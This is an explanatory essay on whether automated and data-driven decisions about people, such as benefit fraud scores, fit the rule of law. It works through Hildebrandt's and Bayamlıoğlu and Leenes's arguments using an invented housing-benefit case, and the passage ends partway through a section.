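# Automated decisions about people and the rule of law: the arguments of Hildebrandt and of Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes

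## What the rule of law asks of a decision about a person

The rule of law requires those who hold public power to use it under known general rules, give reasons for their decisions and answer to independent courts. Aristotle already weighed government by laws against government by men, and the underlying worry has changed little. If officials may decide as they please, everyone else depends on their moods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), the basic demand is that people in authority follow settled public norms rather than their own preferences.

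Governments now use software to make, or help make, many decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or whom the tax office should investigate. Lenders use similar systems to grant or refuse credit. Legal scholars disagree about whether such decisions weaken the rule of law or could serve it better than officials do. They disagree partly about software and partly about what the rule of law requires, which is a much older dispute.

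### Narrow and broad conceptions

On a narrow conception, which theorists also call formal or thin, the rule of law concerns the form of the rules and the way officials apply them, and leaves their content aside. The best-known version is a list of eight principles that the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller published in *The Morality of Law* (1964). In outline, and following the summary that Smuha (2024) gives in *The Rule of Law*, they are:

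- **Generality:** there are general rules, which officials then apply to particular cases.
- **Publicity:** the people who must obey the rules can find out what they are.
- **Prospectivity:** a rule exists before anyone applies it to a case.
- **Intelligibility:** people can understand the rules.
- **Consistency:** the rules do not contradict one another.
- **Practicability:** people are able to do what the rules demand.
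- **Stability:** the rules do not change so often that nobody can plan by them.
- **Congruence:** what officials do matches the rules they have announced.

Publicity and prospectivity matter because a law addresses citizens, who must comply with it, as well as officials, who must act when somebody does not. Officials can act on a secret rule, but it gives the citizen no notice of what the office expects from her or of the grounds on which it may act against her.

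Fuller thought that even these modest demands carry moral weight, because judging someone by an unpublished or retroactive rule shows indifference to her capacity to run her own life. Joseph Raz, the most influential defender of the narrow conception, agreed that predictable law respects people's ability to plan their lives, but denied that predictability makes the law good. He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which is a virtue in a knife whatever someone does with it. Fuller's opponents cited American slave law and apartheid law to make a similar point, that a legislature can draft a monstrous law carefully and courts can administer it evenly.

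Broader conceptions add two things to Fuller's list, and the first is procedure. Fuller's eight principles include no right to a hearing, and the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that they need a matching list of procedural principles. A typical list would give anyone who faces a penalty or serious loss a hearing before an impartial tribunal, a lawyer, the chance to challenge the evidence and to argue about what the law means, and reasons that respond to what they said. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the US detention camp at Guantanamo Bay. The detainees' main demand in the name of the rule of law was a chance to appear before a proper court and answer the evidence against them. Waldron reasons that applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about a dangerous animal or a derelict house, because a person has a view of the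 matter and can state it.

The other addition is a set of substantive requirements, above all respect for human rights. Tom Bingham, a senior British judge, drew up an eight-part list that overlaps with Fuller's on clear and accessible law and also covers fair trials, equality before the law and adequate protection of human rights. He argued that a state that savagely persecutes a minority does not observe the rule of law, no matter how detailed its persecuting statutes are or how faithfully officials follow them. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, agrees. Its *Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) calls the rule of law without access to human rights "an empty shell" and says that an independent and impartial judiciary must be able to review what legislatures and governments do.

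Raz rejected the fuller list because, if the rule of law means the rule of good law, nobody can explain it without first producing a complete social philosophy, and the term then has no separate use. Waldron adds the practical worry that once one political ideal is included, everyone will want their own added, and supporters of private property have as good a claim to try as supporters of social justice. People would then use one phrase for quite different things. Smuha replies that the choice is less stark than this, because a liberal democracy can treat human rights and democracy as minimum standards without admitting every private notion of justice. She also points out that a government with only a checklist of formal features can pick the ones that suit it and defeat the purpose of the rule of law, which is to limit public power and protect people from its abuse. In Europe the question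 is also a legal one, since the rule of law is a binding obligation there and the Council of Europe's bodies read it broadly.

Some of this disagreement is about labels. Raz could condemn a cruel benefits rule as strongly as Bingham, but he would call it unjust rather than a breach of the rule of law. Writers also draw the boundary in different places. Smuha counts an impartial tribunal among the formal requirements, while others treat procedure as a separate category. The choice of conception still matters for software. A program that applies one published rule to everybody does well on generality and consistency, and the eight principles do not require anyone to hear the person first. The philosopher John Tasioulas, writing about judges' use of AI, argues for the formal conception partly because it gives AI the best chance of helping to deliver the rule of law. The same program is harder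 to justify under a conception that starts from hearings and rights.

### Legality, legal effect and decision rules

Both conceptions include legality, which requires an authority to use only the powers the law gives it, and only for the purposes for which the law gives them. According to the Venice Commission, officials must have authorisation to act, stay within its limits, and follow the law's procedures as well as its content. For example, a housing office with the power to stop benefits that people are not entitled to may not use it to punish tenants who complain about damp.

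Legality demands more than legalism, the view that the rule of law requires only mechanical rule-following. For this reason, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, in *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, rejects applying rules rigidly. She equally rejects letting a judge do whatever seems fair in the single case. She argues that a court has to keep general rules and particular facts in tension, without disregarding either.

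A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or duties that the law attaches to stated conditions. If the housing office writes to a tenant that her benefit has ended, and the conditions for ending it are met, she loses a right to be paid. The same letter from a neighbour would have no legal effect. The office could be wrong about the conditions, so someone else must be able to check whether they are met. Hildebrandt gives the final decision on legal effect to an independent court, so that neither the legislature nor the administration judges its own case.

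A decision rule is the standard that turns facts about a person into an outcome. People can write the rule, as legislators do in a statute and programmers do in code, or a computer can derive it from past data. Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams (2019) base their study of automated government on the distinction between rules that people program in advance and rules that a system infers from historic data. To derive a rule from data, developers most commonly collect many old cases and label each with its outcome. An algorithm then adjusts a formula until it reproduces the labels reasonably well, and the office applies the formula to new people. The formula records which features tended to go together with which outcomes but not why, and often no one can state the resulting rule in ordinary words.

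An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or in effect determines. The term covers both kinds of rule, and *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins 2021) also counts systems of both kinds as automated. Software may issue the decision itself, recommend one for an official to approve, or supply a single fact, such as a claimant's recorded income. If an official approves every recommendation without looking into it, the software in effect determines the decisions, even if the official signs them.

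Most of the theory concerns public power, and a bank that refuses a loan is not a public authority. But the Venice Commission holds that the rule of law must also apply, with adjustments, to private firms that perform public tasks or have power over people comparable to a state's.

### One decision made in three ways

The following case and statute are invented to illustrate the differences. Ms A receives housing benefit as a single person. One month the housing office stops the payment because it believes that she lives with a partner whom she has not declared. The statute requires claimants to declare a partner they live with, and allows the office to stop the benefit if they do not. In all three versions that follow, the legal effect is that Ms A loses her right to the payment, but the office reaches its decision differently in each.

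In the first version an official applies the statute. A neighbour has reported a man who comes and goes, and the official must decide whether he lives with Ms A and whether he is her partner in the sense of the statute. The statute's wording leaves room for judgment. Ms A can read the statute herself, so she needs the office to give her the evidence against her and the official's reasons. She can then answer on the facts (the man has a flat of his own and can show the lease) or on the law (someone who stays at weekends is not living with her). If the official is not persuaded, she can appeal, and a court may read the statute differently. None of this guarantees her a good decision. The official may be careless or prejudiced, and a colleague might have decided the same case differently.

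In the second version, a program stops the payment if the population register shows two adults at her address. Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit, from a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The programmers have replaced a standard with a rule. The program will treat all such addresses alike, but its condition differs from the one in the statute. A lodger, a grown-up son or a former tenant who never changed his registration would trigger it just as a partner would.

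Ms A therefore needs to know that this condition exists, which she cannot learn from a letter that merely cites the statute. She also needs to know what the register shows. If the entry is out of date, she must get it corrected, possibly at a different office, and then have her claim run again. If the entry is right and the second adult is her brother, correcting data will not help. Her complaint is then that the decision was unlawful, since the statute gives the office no power to stop a benefit because a claimant shares her home with a brother. She must take that complaint to somebody with the authority to set aside the program's result.

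In the third version, a model learned from past cases gives Ms A a fraud score of 0.82, and the office stops payment at any score of 0.80 or more. The score measures how closely her record resembles those of earlier claimants whom the office labelled as fraudulent. It does not establish that she has a partner, and it can be read as an 82 per cent chance of fraud only if somebody has checked that about 82 in every 100 people with such a score committed fraud. The decision rule combines a formula that the computer derived from the old cases with a threshold that people chose, and if they had chosen 0.85, Ms A would still have her benefit.

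Ms A would first need to learn that there was a score. She would then need to know which data about her went into it and whether they were correct, what raised her score, which old cases the office had counted as fraud and on what evidence, and who chose the 0.80 threshold. She could use some of this alone, for instance to correct a wrong date of birth, but she would need a statistician for much of it. Even if she answers the accusation by proving beyond doubt that she lives alone, her score may stay at 0.82, because the model does not use anything she has proved. She would have to persuade someone who can overrule the score, or argue before a court that the statute does not allow the office to stop a benefit because a claimant resembles other people.

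### The authors and the positions

Hildebrandt is a lawyer and philosopher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. She sets out her theory at length in her books *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015) and *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk* (2020), and applies it to systems that learn from data in her article *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* (2018). Emre Bayamlıoğlu and Ronald Leenes worked together at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, where Leenes also edited the journal TechReg. Their joint article, *The 'rule of law' implications of data-driven decision-making* (2018), treats automated decisions with legal effects as a form of techno-regulation, which means using the design of technology to steer what people do or what happens to them. Writing alone, Bayamlıoğlu has proposed that critics focus more on the norms in such systems' behaviour than on their inner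 mechanics.

The two arguments overlap but differ. Hildebrandt argues that people can contest written law because someone always has to interpret it, and she fears that people may lose this chance when software settles the interpretation in advance. Her concern applies to both the second and third versions of Ms A's case. Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes focus on the shift from decision rules that people consciously design to rules derived from data, so their argument applies mainly to the fraud score.

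Others expect automation to help. Lord Sales, a judge of the United Kingdom Supreme Court, argued in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023) that accurate software can promote the rule of law by applying rules consistently, which removes caprice. He also argued that a well-built system leaves a record from which a reviewer can reconstruct the decision. Zalnieriute and colleagues conclude that automation can both enhance rule-of-law values and detract from them. One could also hold that people should make some decisions even where software would make fewer mistakes. Someone with this view could object to how the office treated Ms A in the third version even if she did have an undeclared partner.

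## Hildebrandt: written law can be contested because it must be interpreted

Hildebrandt's argument begins with the language of statutes. A word such as "partner" plainly fits some couples and only arguably fits others. Following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, she calls this the open texture of legal concepts. Better drafting can reduce it but never remove it, because the next claimant may live in an arrangement that nobody in parliament thought of. On this view, applying a written norm always involves interpreting it. An official who applies the housing statute to Ms A must decide whether a man who stays four nights a week "lives with" her, even if the official does so in a second without noticing.

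The words of a statute can be read in more than one way, so an official who picks a reading owes reasons for it. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, therefore describes interpretation as construction rather than description. Ms A can dispute the official's reasons by offering a different reading of the same words. But she and the office could go on like this indefinitely, and until somebody ends the dispute, neither knows whether the office owes her money. Hildebrandt argues that an independent court must end it, that the court must justify its own reading from the statute and earlier judgments, and that its ruling then guides later cases. Hildebrandt thinks the rule of law needs both the chance to dispute a reading, which she calls contestability, and a ruling that ends the dispute, which she calls closure.

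Hildebrandt reads Montesquieu's remark that the judge is the mouth of the law as a reply to an older maxim that gave that role to the king. She takes this reading from the legal historian K. M. Schönfeld and prefers it to the one common among lawyers, that judges should apply the law mechanically. A king who decides what his own rules mean can use them as he likes, which Hildebrandt calls rule by law. If courts decide what the rules mean, the king is subject to the law too.

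Hildebrandt calls this kind of law "text-driven law", a name that reflects a claim about technology. A speaker can correct a listener who has misunderstood, but the author of a printed statute cannot correct thousands of readers in distant towns, and after an election the legislature that wrote it may no longer exist. Readers have to work out the meaning from the text, so legislators lose some control over what they have enacted. Hildebrandt thinks this loss of control helped bring rulers under their own law, though it was not enough by itself. According to the *Conclusions* of COHUBICOL, a European research project on computational law that she led, printing neither caused nor logically implied the rule of law but "afforded" it, a term from the psychologist James Gibson for what an environment offers an animal. This modest claim is hard to refute. It is consistent with the existence of many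 states that print their statutes but have no independent courts, since people may fail to take an opportunity.

Hildebrandt defends vague wording in law because it lets courts fit old rules to new circumstances without waiting for a new statute. She also agrees with Waldron that a norm has a firmer hold if people can argue about it than if an authority simply enforces it. In *Introductory Address*, she goes further and defends the gap between a rule and its execution, because it allows a court to step in between those who make or enforce a rule and the person they apply it to. Closing the gap, she argues, would let the government judge its own case. As she reads them, many advocates of legal software think a smaller gap makes a better legal system, because they take the rule of law to mean that authorities carry out enacted rules without exception.

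### Legal effect as something people do with words

When the housing office acts against Ms A, a computer may stop the payment, but whether she has lost her right to it is a different question. COHUBICOL explains the difference with speech act theory, which concerns what people do by saying something. A registrar who says "I declare you husband and wife" creates a marriage rather than reporting one, provided that she has the authority and the couple meet the conditions. Legislatures, judges and the parties to a contract change rights and duties in the same way. A contract of sale, for example, creates duties to deliver and to pay, which exist before anybody has done either.

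A legal effect is therefore not a physical consequence. COHUBICOL gives the example of a crime, whose legal effect is that the offender becomes punishable. Whether anyone punishes her depends, among other things, on the police finding her. COHUBICOL also denies that a legal effect is a logical inference, although an offender seems to become punishable as soon as she meets the conditions in the criminal code. The legislature had to enact the code first, and a court must still choose the applicable norm, interpret it and decide whether the facts fall under it. The court should be able to set out its conclusion afterwards as a syllogism, but it cannot derive the premises from logic.

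So if the second adult at Ms A's address is her brother, the program has stopped her money without ending her right to it, and the office owes her the arrears. A correct forecast also cannot replace a legal reason. Hildebrandt points out that a judge's hot temper or bad diet may have influenced a ruling, but only the applicable law can support it. She quotes a similar point from the Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation. An algorithm may predict the outcome of a lawsuit reasonably well without relying on the merits of the case, so it cannot supply the justification the law requires.

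### Code and the frozen future

Hildebrandt contrasts text-driven law with two newer kinds. Code-driven law consists of legal norms or policies that a legislature, a public authority or a contracting party has written in computer code. One example is a "smart contract" that carries out its own terms. Another is the Rules as Code movement, which COHUBICOL, using a definition from an OECD working paper, describes as drafting rules so that computers can read and use them. Data-driven law relies on patterns in past cases, for instance to predict judgments. *Law As Computation in the Era of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Hildebrandt 2017) deals with data-driven law. Many systems combine the two kinds. In the third version of Ms A's case, a learned model produces the score, and ordinary code stops the payment at 0.80.

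A programmer who turns a statute into code works under three constraints that the drafter of a text does not face. She must formalise each requirement as "if this, then that", so that the computer can deduce a result. To do this, she must disambiguate the terms, for example by deciding exactly which households count as a couple living together. She is then already interpreting the statute, before Ms A has applied for anything. She also cannot assume that the finished rules are complete and consistent, so that they give an answer in every case and never two conflicting ones. Hildebrandt connects this limit with results in mathematical logic by Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. They show, among other things, that no general procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever stop running.

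The argument depends less on the theorems than on the need to disambiguate. The theorems rule out a method that works for all programs, but a benefits rule is a very simple program, and its programmers can often prove that it meets its specification. Such a proof cannot show that the specification matches the statute. If the programmers wrote "two registered adults" where the statute says "partner", a bug-free program will still stop Ms A's benefit because of her brother. Georgosouli (2023), in *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK*, finds a similar limit in finance. British regulators have been experimenting with turning their rulebooks into executable code, partly because they believe this would make human interpretation unnecessary. Georgosouli replies that only some of the content can be translated into code, and that regulators also need interpretation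 for their own legitimacy.

In text-driven law a legislature enacts a rule, officials interpret and apply it, and a court may later correct them. Code-driven law, Hildebrandt writes, folds enactment, interpretation and application "into one stroke". The condition the programmers wrote both fixes what the rule means and stops the payment when the register changes. No official considers Ms A's case first, so nobody has the chance to notice that the other adult has the same surname and parents as she does.

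The phrase fits best where a legislature enacts the code itself. In Ms A's case the statute still exists in words, so a court can compare the program with it and find the program wrong. Hildebrandt accepts this, but she expects so many people to sue over being misclassified that the lawsuits would use up the savings. The legislature might then restrict appeals, which would let authorities apply arbitrary norms with perfect consistency. Each step is plausible, but this is a forecast, and a legislature could as easily respond to the lawsuits by ordering the office to repair the program.

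Hildebrandt says programmers are "freezing the future" when they fix the meaning of a rule at the time they write the program. Suppose Ms A has separated from her partner, but he still sleeps in the spare room because he cannot find an affordable flat. If the programmers did not think of such couples, the program counts two adults. They can add a branch for this case and another for the next, but in Hildebrandt's view the decision tree will always lag behind events, because no amount of information can remove the uncertainty about what people will do.

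One objection is that software is easier to change than officials are. After a court ruling, programmers can correct one program overnight, while a thousand caseworkers may take years to absorb the ruling, and some never will. This is a real advantage, but only once somebody has noticed the problem. A caseworker interpreting the word "partner" can make allowances for the first separated couple they see, whereas a program can do so only after someone has corrected it.

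### Learned models and the scaled past

Retraining a learned model on new cases does not fully answer the charge of rigidity because, as Hildebrandt argues, no one can train a model on future data. A model works for new cases only to the extent that they resemble the old ones (technically, come from nearly the same distribution), and the office does not yet know how closely they do when it uses the model. If rents rise and many grown-up children move back in with their parents, a fraud model trained on data from when rents were lower may misjudge many households at once. Retraining helps later, but someone must still decide in advance what the system should do with each new output, for instance by setting a threshold.

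Hildebrandt says without qualification that the assumption of similarity is incorrect, which is too strong. Many patterns last long enough to be useful for another year, and insurers' business depends on them. But an office often learns that a pattern has changed only from its mistakes, and by then people like Ms A have gone without their rent money.

Predictions also change the behaviour they predict. Suppose the fraud score rises with every change of registered address. Claimants who hear of this, including honest ones, stop reporting their moves, and the feature loses its predictive value. Economists know versions of this problem as Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it as a measure ceasing to be a good measure when it becomes a target. A prediction can also produce the evidence that confirms it. Hildebrandt asks what happens if policing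 software directs more attention to certain groups and the police then charge their members more often than their share of offences warrants. Those charges would then become training data for the next model.

Hildebrandt traces these effects to what the sociologists Talcott Parsons and Niklas Luhmann called double contingency. People decide how to act by anticipating how others will interpret their actions, while those others do the same. When a prediction is published, or even suspected, people have to anticipate its effects too, so she concludes that predictions extend the uncertainty their users hoped to reduce. Some forecasts surely reduce uncertainty, such as an estimate of how many people will claim a benefit next winter. Her conclusion is most convincing where an authority acts on forecasts about individuals who can find out about them and change their behaviour.

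A system scales the past, in Hildebrandt's sense, because it draws on earlier decisions, cannot go beyond them, and applies what it took from them to everyone who comes later. If officials in one town tended to accuse single mothers on thin evidence, a system trained on their files may extend that suspicion to claimants across the country. Courts that follow precedent also carry the past forward, but a court can hold that the new case differs from the old one or that the old ruling was wrong, and it has to say why.

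The legal scholar Pauline McBride, who worked on the same project, adds that learned systems are further from the law than coded rules are. In *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, she writes that programmers at least put a legal rule into their code, however imperfectly, whereas a learned model starts from earlier decisions and contains no explicit legal rule. Ms A can point out that the program has "two adults" where the statute has "partner", but a model that reproduces a pattern contains no comparable sentence for her to point to.

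Large language models, which came into wide use after Hildebrandt wrote *Code-Driven Law*, do not fit neatly into her scheme. They learn from data, but they can also take in the statute and Ms A's letter, apply the word "partner" without a predefined meaning, and write out reasons. They do not need rules to be formalised and disambiguated in the way a decision tree does. McBride objects that such text only resembles legal reasoning, because a statistical process produces it. She also argued, when GPT-4 was new, that these systems could not link a result to a legal justification. That no longer holds, because models can now draft a complete judgment. Hildebrandt's demand for independent closure depends less on the state of technology. She asks what would happen if courts used the same software as the public prosecutor. If one model wrote both the housing office's decision and the ruling on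 Ms A's appeal, the ruling would not be an independent check on the decision, even if both gave good reasons.

### Certainty, justice and purpose

Hildebrandt draws on the German legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch to explain what a court should do with the freedom that text leaves it. Radbruch held that law has three aims. It should give people certainty, so that they can foresee the consequences of their actions. It should do justice, which for Hildebrandt means treating equal cases equally and keeping punishment or compensation in proportion to the wrong. And it should serve the goals that the legislature has chosen, such as housing people who cannot pay their rent.

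These aims often conflict. The rule that any second adult ends the benefit is easy to predict, at least for someone who knows about it. Justice requires the office to ask whether a woman who lives with her brother is really in the same position as a woman who hides a partner. Purpose raises the further question of whether the legislature wanted to stop paying the first woman's rent at all. Radbruch thought that a judge must sometimes prefer one aim to another but may not discard the other permanently. According to Hildebrandt, always giving priority to the same aim produces a caricature of law, which is mere politics if that aim is purpose and legalism if it is certainty.

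Hildebrandt argues that legalism fails to provide even certainty, because unexpected events change what a sensible person would take a rule to mean. However, a fixed rule about registered adults does make the program's output predictable, but it does not protect the expectation Ms A formed when she read the statute, which required her to declare a partner and did not mention brothers.

Treating like cases alike requires somebody to decide first which cases are alike. Hildebrandt (2019) notes in *From Text-Driven Law to Data- and Code-Driven Regulation*, a lecture given at King's College, that legalism also hides this decision when officials simply follow the rule. The legal scholar Laurence Diver describes code-driven law as computational legalism for this sort of reason. Legality, by contrast, requires the office to defend its reading of the statute before an independent court. When a Dutch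 colleague, Johan Wolswinkel, proposed a right to algorithmic decision-making as a cure for arbitrary officials, Hildebrandt replied that he had confused legality with legalism, and discretion with arbitrariness. An official with discretion must still act on legal principles and answer for the result, though Wolswinkel could fairly respond that not every official does.

### Law, regulation and advice

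*Code-Driven Law* concludes that code-driven law is public administration or technological management, not law. *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* had already separated law from regulation and asked whether legal prediction software belongs to law or regulation. According to the King's College lecture, lawyers understand law as legislation and case law, and regulation as the rules and policies that authorities make within the discretion the law leaves them. More broadly, the lecture says, law sets binding standards for how people deal with one another and is open to dispute, while regulation steers behaviour by remote control, much as a thermostat keeps a room at a chosen temperature.

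If the housing office's program counted as law, Ms A would have to accept its condition as she accepts the statute. If it is only the office's way of administering the statute, like an internal guideline, the office must justify each result under the statute itself. COHUBICOL holds more generally that norms nobody can contest in court are discipline, management or administration, whatever their makers call them. This risks winning the argument by definition. The classification helps Ms A only if courts adopt it and refuse to treat the program's output as settling her rights.

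Software can also change outcomes without having any legal force. Hildebrandt reserves the term "computational law" for systems whose output has legal effect, as when a legislature gives code the force of law, and she thinks computational law has no future in constitutional democracies. She is more worried about what she calls an "effect on legal effect", where a person still makes the decision but a tool has shaped it. When American courts decide on detention or parole, for example, they consult COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that someone will reoffend. The judge remains fully responsible, but it may be hard to resist a score that seems objective. A system that moves some cases up a court's queue delays others, without anyone having to decide that those should wait. Even drafting a statute in code alongside the official text may lead legislators to prefer rules that a computer can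 handle.

McBride gives further examples. Commercial search engines for lawyers return very different results, and a lawyer is unlikely to cite a case she never sees. A system in Shanghai can alert a judge whose draft judgment departs from earlier ones in similar cases, and two French courts of appeal spent three months testing software meant to make rulings less variable. McBride admits that the consequences are often hard to determine, and we can't tell from these examples how many judgments came out differently. But they show why the influence is difficult to challenge. If an official opens Ms A's file because of a high score, then writes a letter that gives only a reason from the statute, Ms A and the court may never learn about the score.

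Hildebrandt does not conclude that governments should give up software. In *Law as Information in the Era of Data-Driven Agency* (2016), she had already urged lawyers to work with the engineers who design the new technology rather than embrace or reject it. She also calls for this cooperation in her older idea of legal protection by design and her later one of "agonistic machine learning".

### Does the argument idealise written law?

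The argument so far assumes that Ms A can make use of the statute's openness, but she may not be able to. She has just lost her rent money, may be unable to pay a lawyer and may not know that she can appeal. Many people also give up partway through the forms. For someone like her, ambiguous wording mainly gives the official more freedom, and she might be better off with a plain coded rule that she could check herself. Hildebrandt raises a version of this point when she asks whether some legal norms are "algorithmic in and of themselves", so that automation would make their application faster and more reliable. She leaves the question open. But for her, access to justice means being able to contest a decision on legal grounds, not merely logging in to a platform, entering data and receiving a prediction.

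Not every claimant needs to sue, which partly answers the objection. If one tenant persuades a court that a weekend visitor is not a partner, the office should apply the ruling to everyone else, including people who could never have afforded the case. But somebody must still bring the case, and judges must be willing to read the statute in the claimant's favour.

Often they are not. van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law’s Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, gives the example of the Americans with Disabilities Act, which requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people. In the ten years after it took effect, employers won 92 per cent of the court cases, and their victories became precedents against later claimants. Employers may have settled the strongest claims before trial, so the figure does not prove that the judges were wrong. But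 Congress concluded that the courts had read "disability" too narrowly, and it amended the act in 2008, eighteen years after passing it. The claimants had been able to argue in court over an open-textured statute, but its openness mostly helped the employers.

Written law can also be as rigid as code. Tax tables and age limits leave little to interpret, and a claimant filling in a paper form with two boxes already has to describe her household in terms that may not fit it. Van Grunsven cites the US Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which some liberal legislators supported as a remedy for biased judges. It replaced most of a federal judge's discretion with something close to a calculation, without using a computer. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that binding sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial and made them advisory. Hildebrandt could cite that ruling as evidence that people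 can challenge even mechanical rules if they are written on paper, although judges had by then been sentencing people under the guidelines for almost two decades. Van Grunsven remains mostly pessimistic about AI in adjudication despite these failures of ordinary law.

In *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law*, Hildebrandt concedes that nobody could take legal protection for granted under text-driven law either, which answers much of this criticism. She says that protection depends on institutions with the power to check one another, and that it must not depend on the state's willingness to protect people. This makes her theory more believable as history, but it also makes protection depend less on the text and more on the courts. Ms A can contest a good deal even when the law is unambiguous. She can show that the register is out of date, or argue that a clear rule breaches the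 constitution. A court with the power to set aside a program's result can hear either complaint.

Open wording matters most to claimants whose situation nobody foresaw, like the woman whose former partner still lives in the spare room. The register is correct, and no constitutional right is obviously at stake. She has a case only because the statute says "partner" and she can argue that he no longer is one. If the legislature had enacted the two-adult condition, in code or in equally rigid prose, she could challenge the rule as a whole but not how it applies to her.

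## Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes: what is lost when decision rules are learned from data

Even with a rigid rule, somebody decided that a housing benefit should end when two adults are registered, and Ms A can demand that the office defend that decision. Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes are concerned with rules that nobody chose in this way, because a computer derived them from data. They discuss these rules as part of techno-regulation, a subject older than machine learning.

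### Steering people through the design of things

Drivers can ignore a speed limit on a road sign, but a concrete speed bump damages their cars if they do. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, takes this example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who wrote that engineers had delegated the enforcement of the limit to concrete. Günther then adds a control module that keeps the car within the limit whatever the driver wants. Lawrence Lessig made the idea of regulation through technology familiar to lawyers in the 1990s by comparing software with architecture, since both limit how people can behave. Leenes took it up in a 2011 article, *Framing Techno-Regulation*, which covers its use by states and by private parties.

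The legal scholar Roger Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for the stronger measures, which remove the option of breaking a rule. In one of his examples, which Ződi and Bódig (2025), in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, call instructive, golf players at first face a penalty for driving their carts off the designated path. Later the carts have satellite control and cannot leave the path. Brownsword argues that the players are then no longer subject to a norm, because a norm concerns what someone ought to do, and the new carts only determine what is possible. Brownsword (2016), in *Technological management and the rule of law*, asks whether Fuller's principles can still apply, at least in spirit, to such measures. The question is fair because publicity and intelligibility matter most to someone who has to read a rule and decide whether to follow it.

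A program that decides housing benefit leaves Ms A free to live with whomever she likes and changes only what happens to her afterwards, so it is not much like the golf cart. Brownsword puts automating rule-based decisions in a separate category from technological management. Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes use a wider term, techno-regulation, and count automated decision-making with legal effects as one type of it.

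*On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions* (Bayamlıoğlu, 2018) gives a reason that would support this classification. A regulatory system pursues goals, and its responses to inputs reflect the values and assumptions in its rules, so critics can examine those rules as they would a regulator's. The consequences of a decision also influence how people behave. For example, a claimant who has heard that a second registered adult ends the benefit may refuse to let her brother register at her address, even though the statute would allow it.

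### From designed rules to derived ones

According to Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes, automated systems in the public sector traditionally applied norms that people had consciously designed, but public bodies increasingly use data science to devise the norms. The authors see friction between this method and the principle that public decisions must follow the rule of law.

Suppose officials at the housing office are writing a rule about overnight visitors. One proposes that four nights a week should count as living together. Another objects that this would include a man who works shifts nearby, and they settle on five. The rule may be bad, but somebody considered the shift worker, and the minutes may record why the others thought five nights was enough.

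Suppose instead that a data scientist gives a learning algorithm forty facts about each of several thousand past claimants, and the algorithm assigns a heavy weight to the number of times a claimant has moved house. No official proposed that moving should count against anyone, and nobody considered that people who flee a violent partner also move often. If Ms A asks why her moves raised her score, the truthful answer is that counting them made the model fit the past cases better.

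People still make many of the choices, however. Bayamlıoğlu identifies two places where norms enter such a system. Developers choose and construct the features, the facts about a person that the model uses. If they treat an online search for deep fryers as a sign that someone eats fried food, and fried food as a health risk, they have adopted a norm about what counts as evidence. Somebody must also decide what follows from the model's output, such as how far a given health risk should raise an insurance premium, or what score is enough for a loan and why. In Ms A's case, people decided to feed her address history into the model and to stop payments at 0.80, and the algorithm supplied only the weights.

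So the people who made a learned rule may be hard to identify, and perhaps none of them chose the part that mattered. Bayamlıoğlu points out that data brokers, public and private clients, service providers, programmers and system designers may each be responsible for part of the decision, and that their interests may conflict.

The 2018 article discusses three challenges that decision rules learned from data pose to the rule of law, under the headings of law as a normative, a causative and a moral enterprise. Bayamlıoğlu's own paper on contestation examines several of the same difficulties in detail, though not under these headings.

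### Law as a normative enterprise

Legal norms state what ought to happen. Bayamlıoğlu, following Raz, holds that facts alone cannot provide "reasons for action". It may be a fact that claimants who moved four times in five years committed fraud more often than others. That fact implies nothing about what the office should do to such people until somebody adds a norm, for example that the office should visit those most likely to be cheating.

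A learned rule is awkward because it has the form of a norm but describes past decisions. "Stop the payment at 0.80" reads like an instruction, but the score summarises how officials labelled earlier files. When the office applies the rule, it makes past practice the standard officials ought to follow, even though nobody has argued that the practice was right.

Greenstein (2021), in *Preserving the rule of law in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)*, takes from the 2018 article the idea that the rule of law depends on two kinds of transparency. Citizens should have access to rule-making through their political representatives, and they should be able to contest the rules' enforcement. Parliament debated whether a partner's income should affect housing benefit, but it never debated the weight on house moves, and a member who opposed that weight would have had no clause to amend.

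The best reply is that the "ought" can come from the legislature while the model supplies a fact. A statute might order an inspection of the dykes whenever the river rises above four metres. The gauge contains no norm, but nobody thinks the inspection therefore lacks democratic authority. In the same way, parliament could allow the office to visit claimants whose records indicate a high risk of fraud, and leave statisticians to measure the risk. More generally, Galetta and Hofmann (2023) argue in *Evolving AI-based automation* that the basic legal requirements for public decisions stay the same however the technology develops, because principles of the rule of law and good administration fix them. If the office ends Ms A's benefit on a score alone, it breaks the statute, just as it would if it decided by tossing a coin.

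This reply correctly shows that a learned rule does not become law merely because an office uses it. But the comparison with the gauge depends on everybody knowing what the instrument measures. Four metres of water will mean the same thing next year, whereas the meaning of "high risk" depends on the latest version of the model and the latest files. If a parliament made the score itself a ground for stopping benefits, it would supply an "ought", and its statute would be valid on a narrow view of legality. Yet the actual condition for losing benefits would change with each retraining, without a parliamentary vote.

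### Law as a causative enterprise

This heading most naturally refers to how law ties consequences to people's actions or circumstances. A driver pays damages because her speeding injured someone. Ms A loses her benefit because she lives with an undeclared partner. In both cases, the reason for the outcome is a claim about that particular person, which she can deny.

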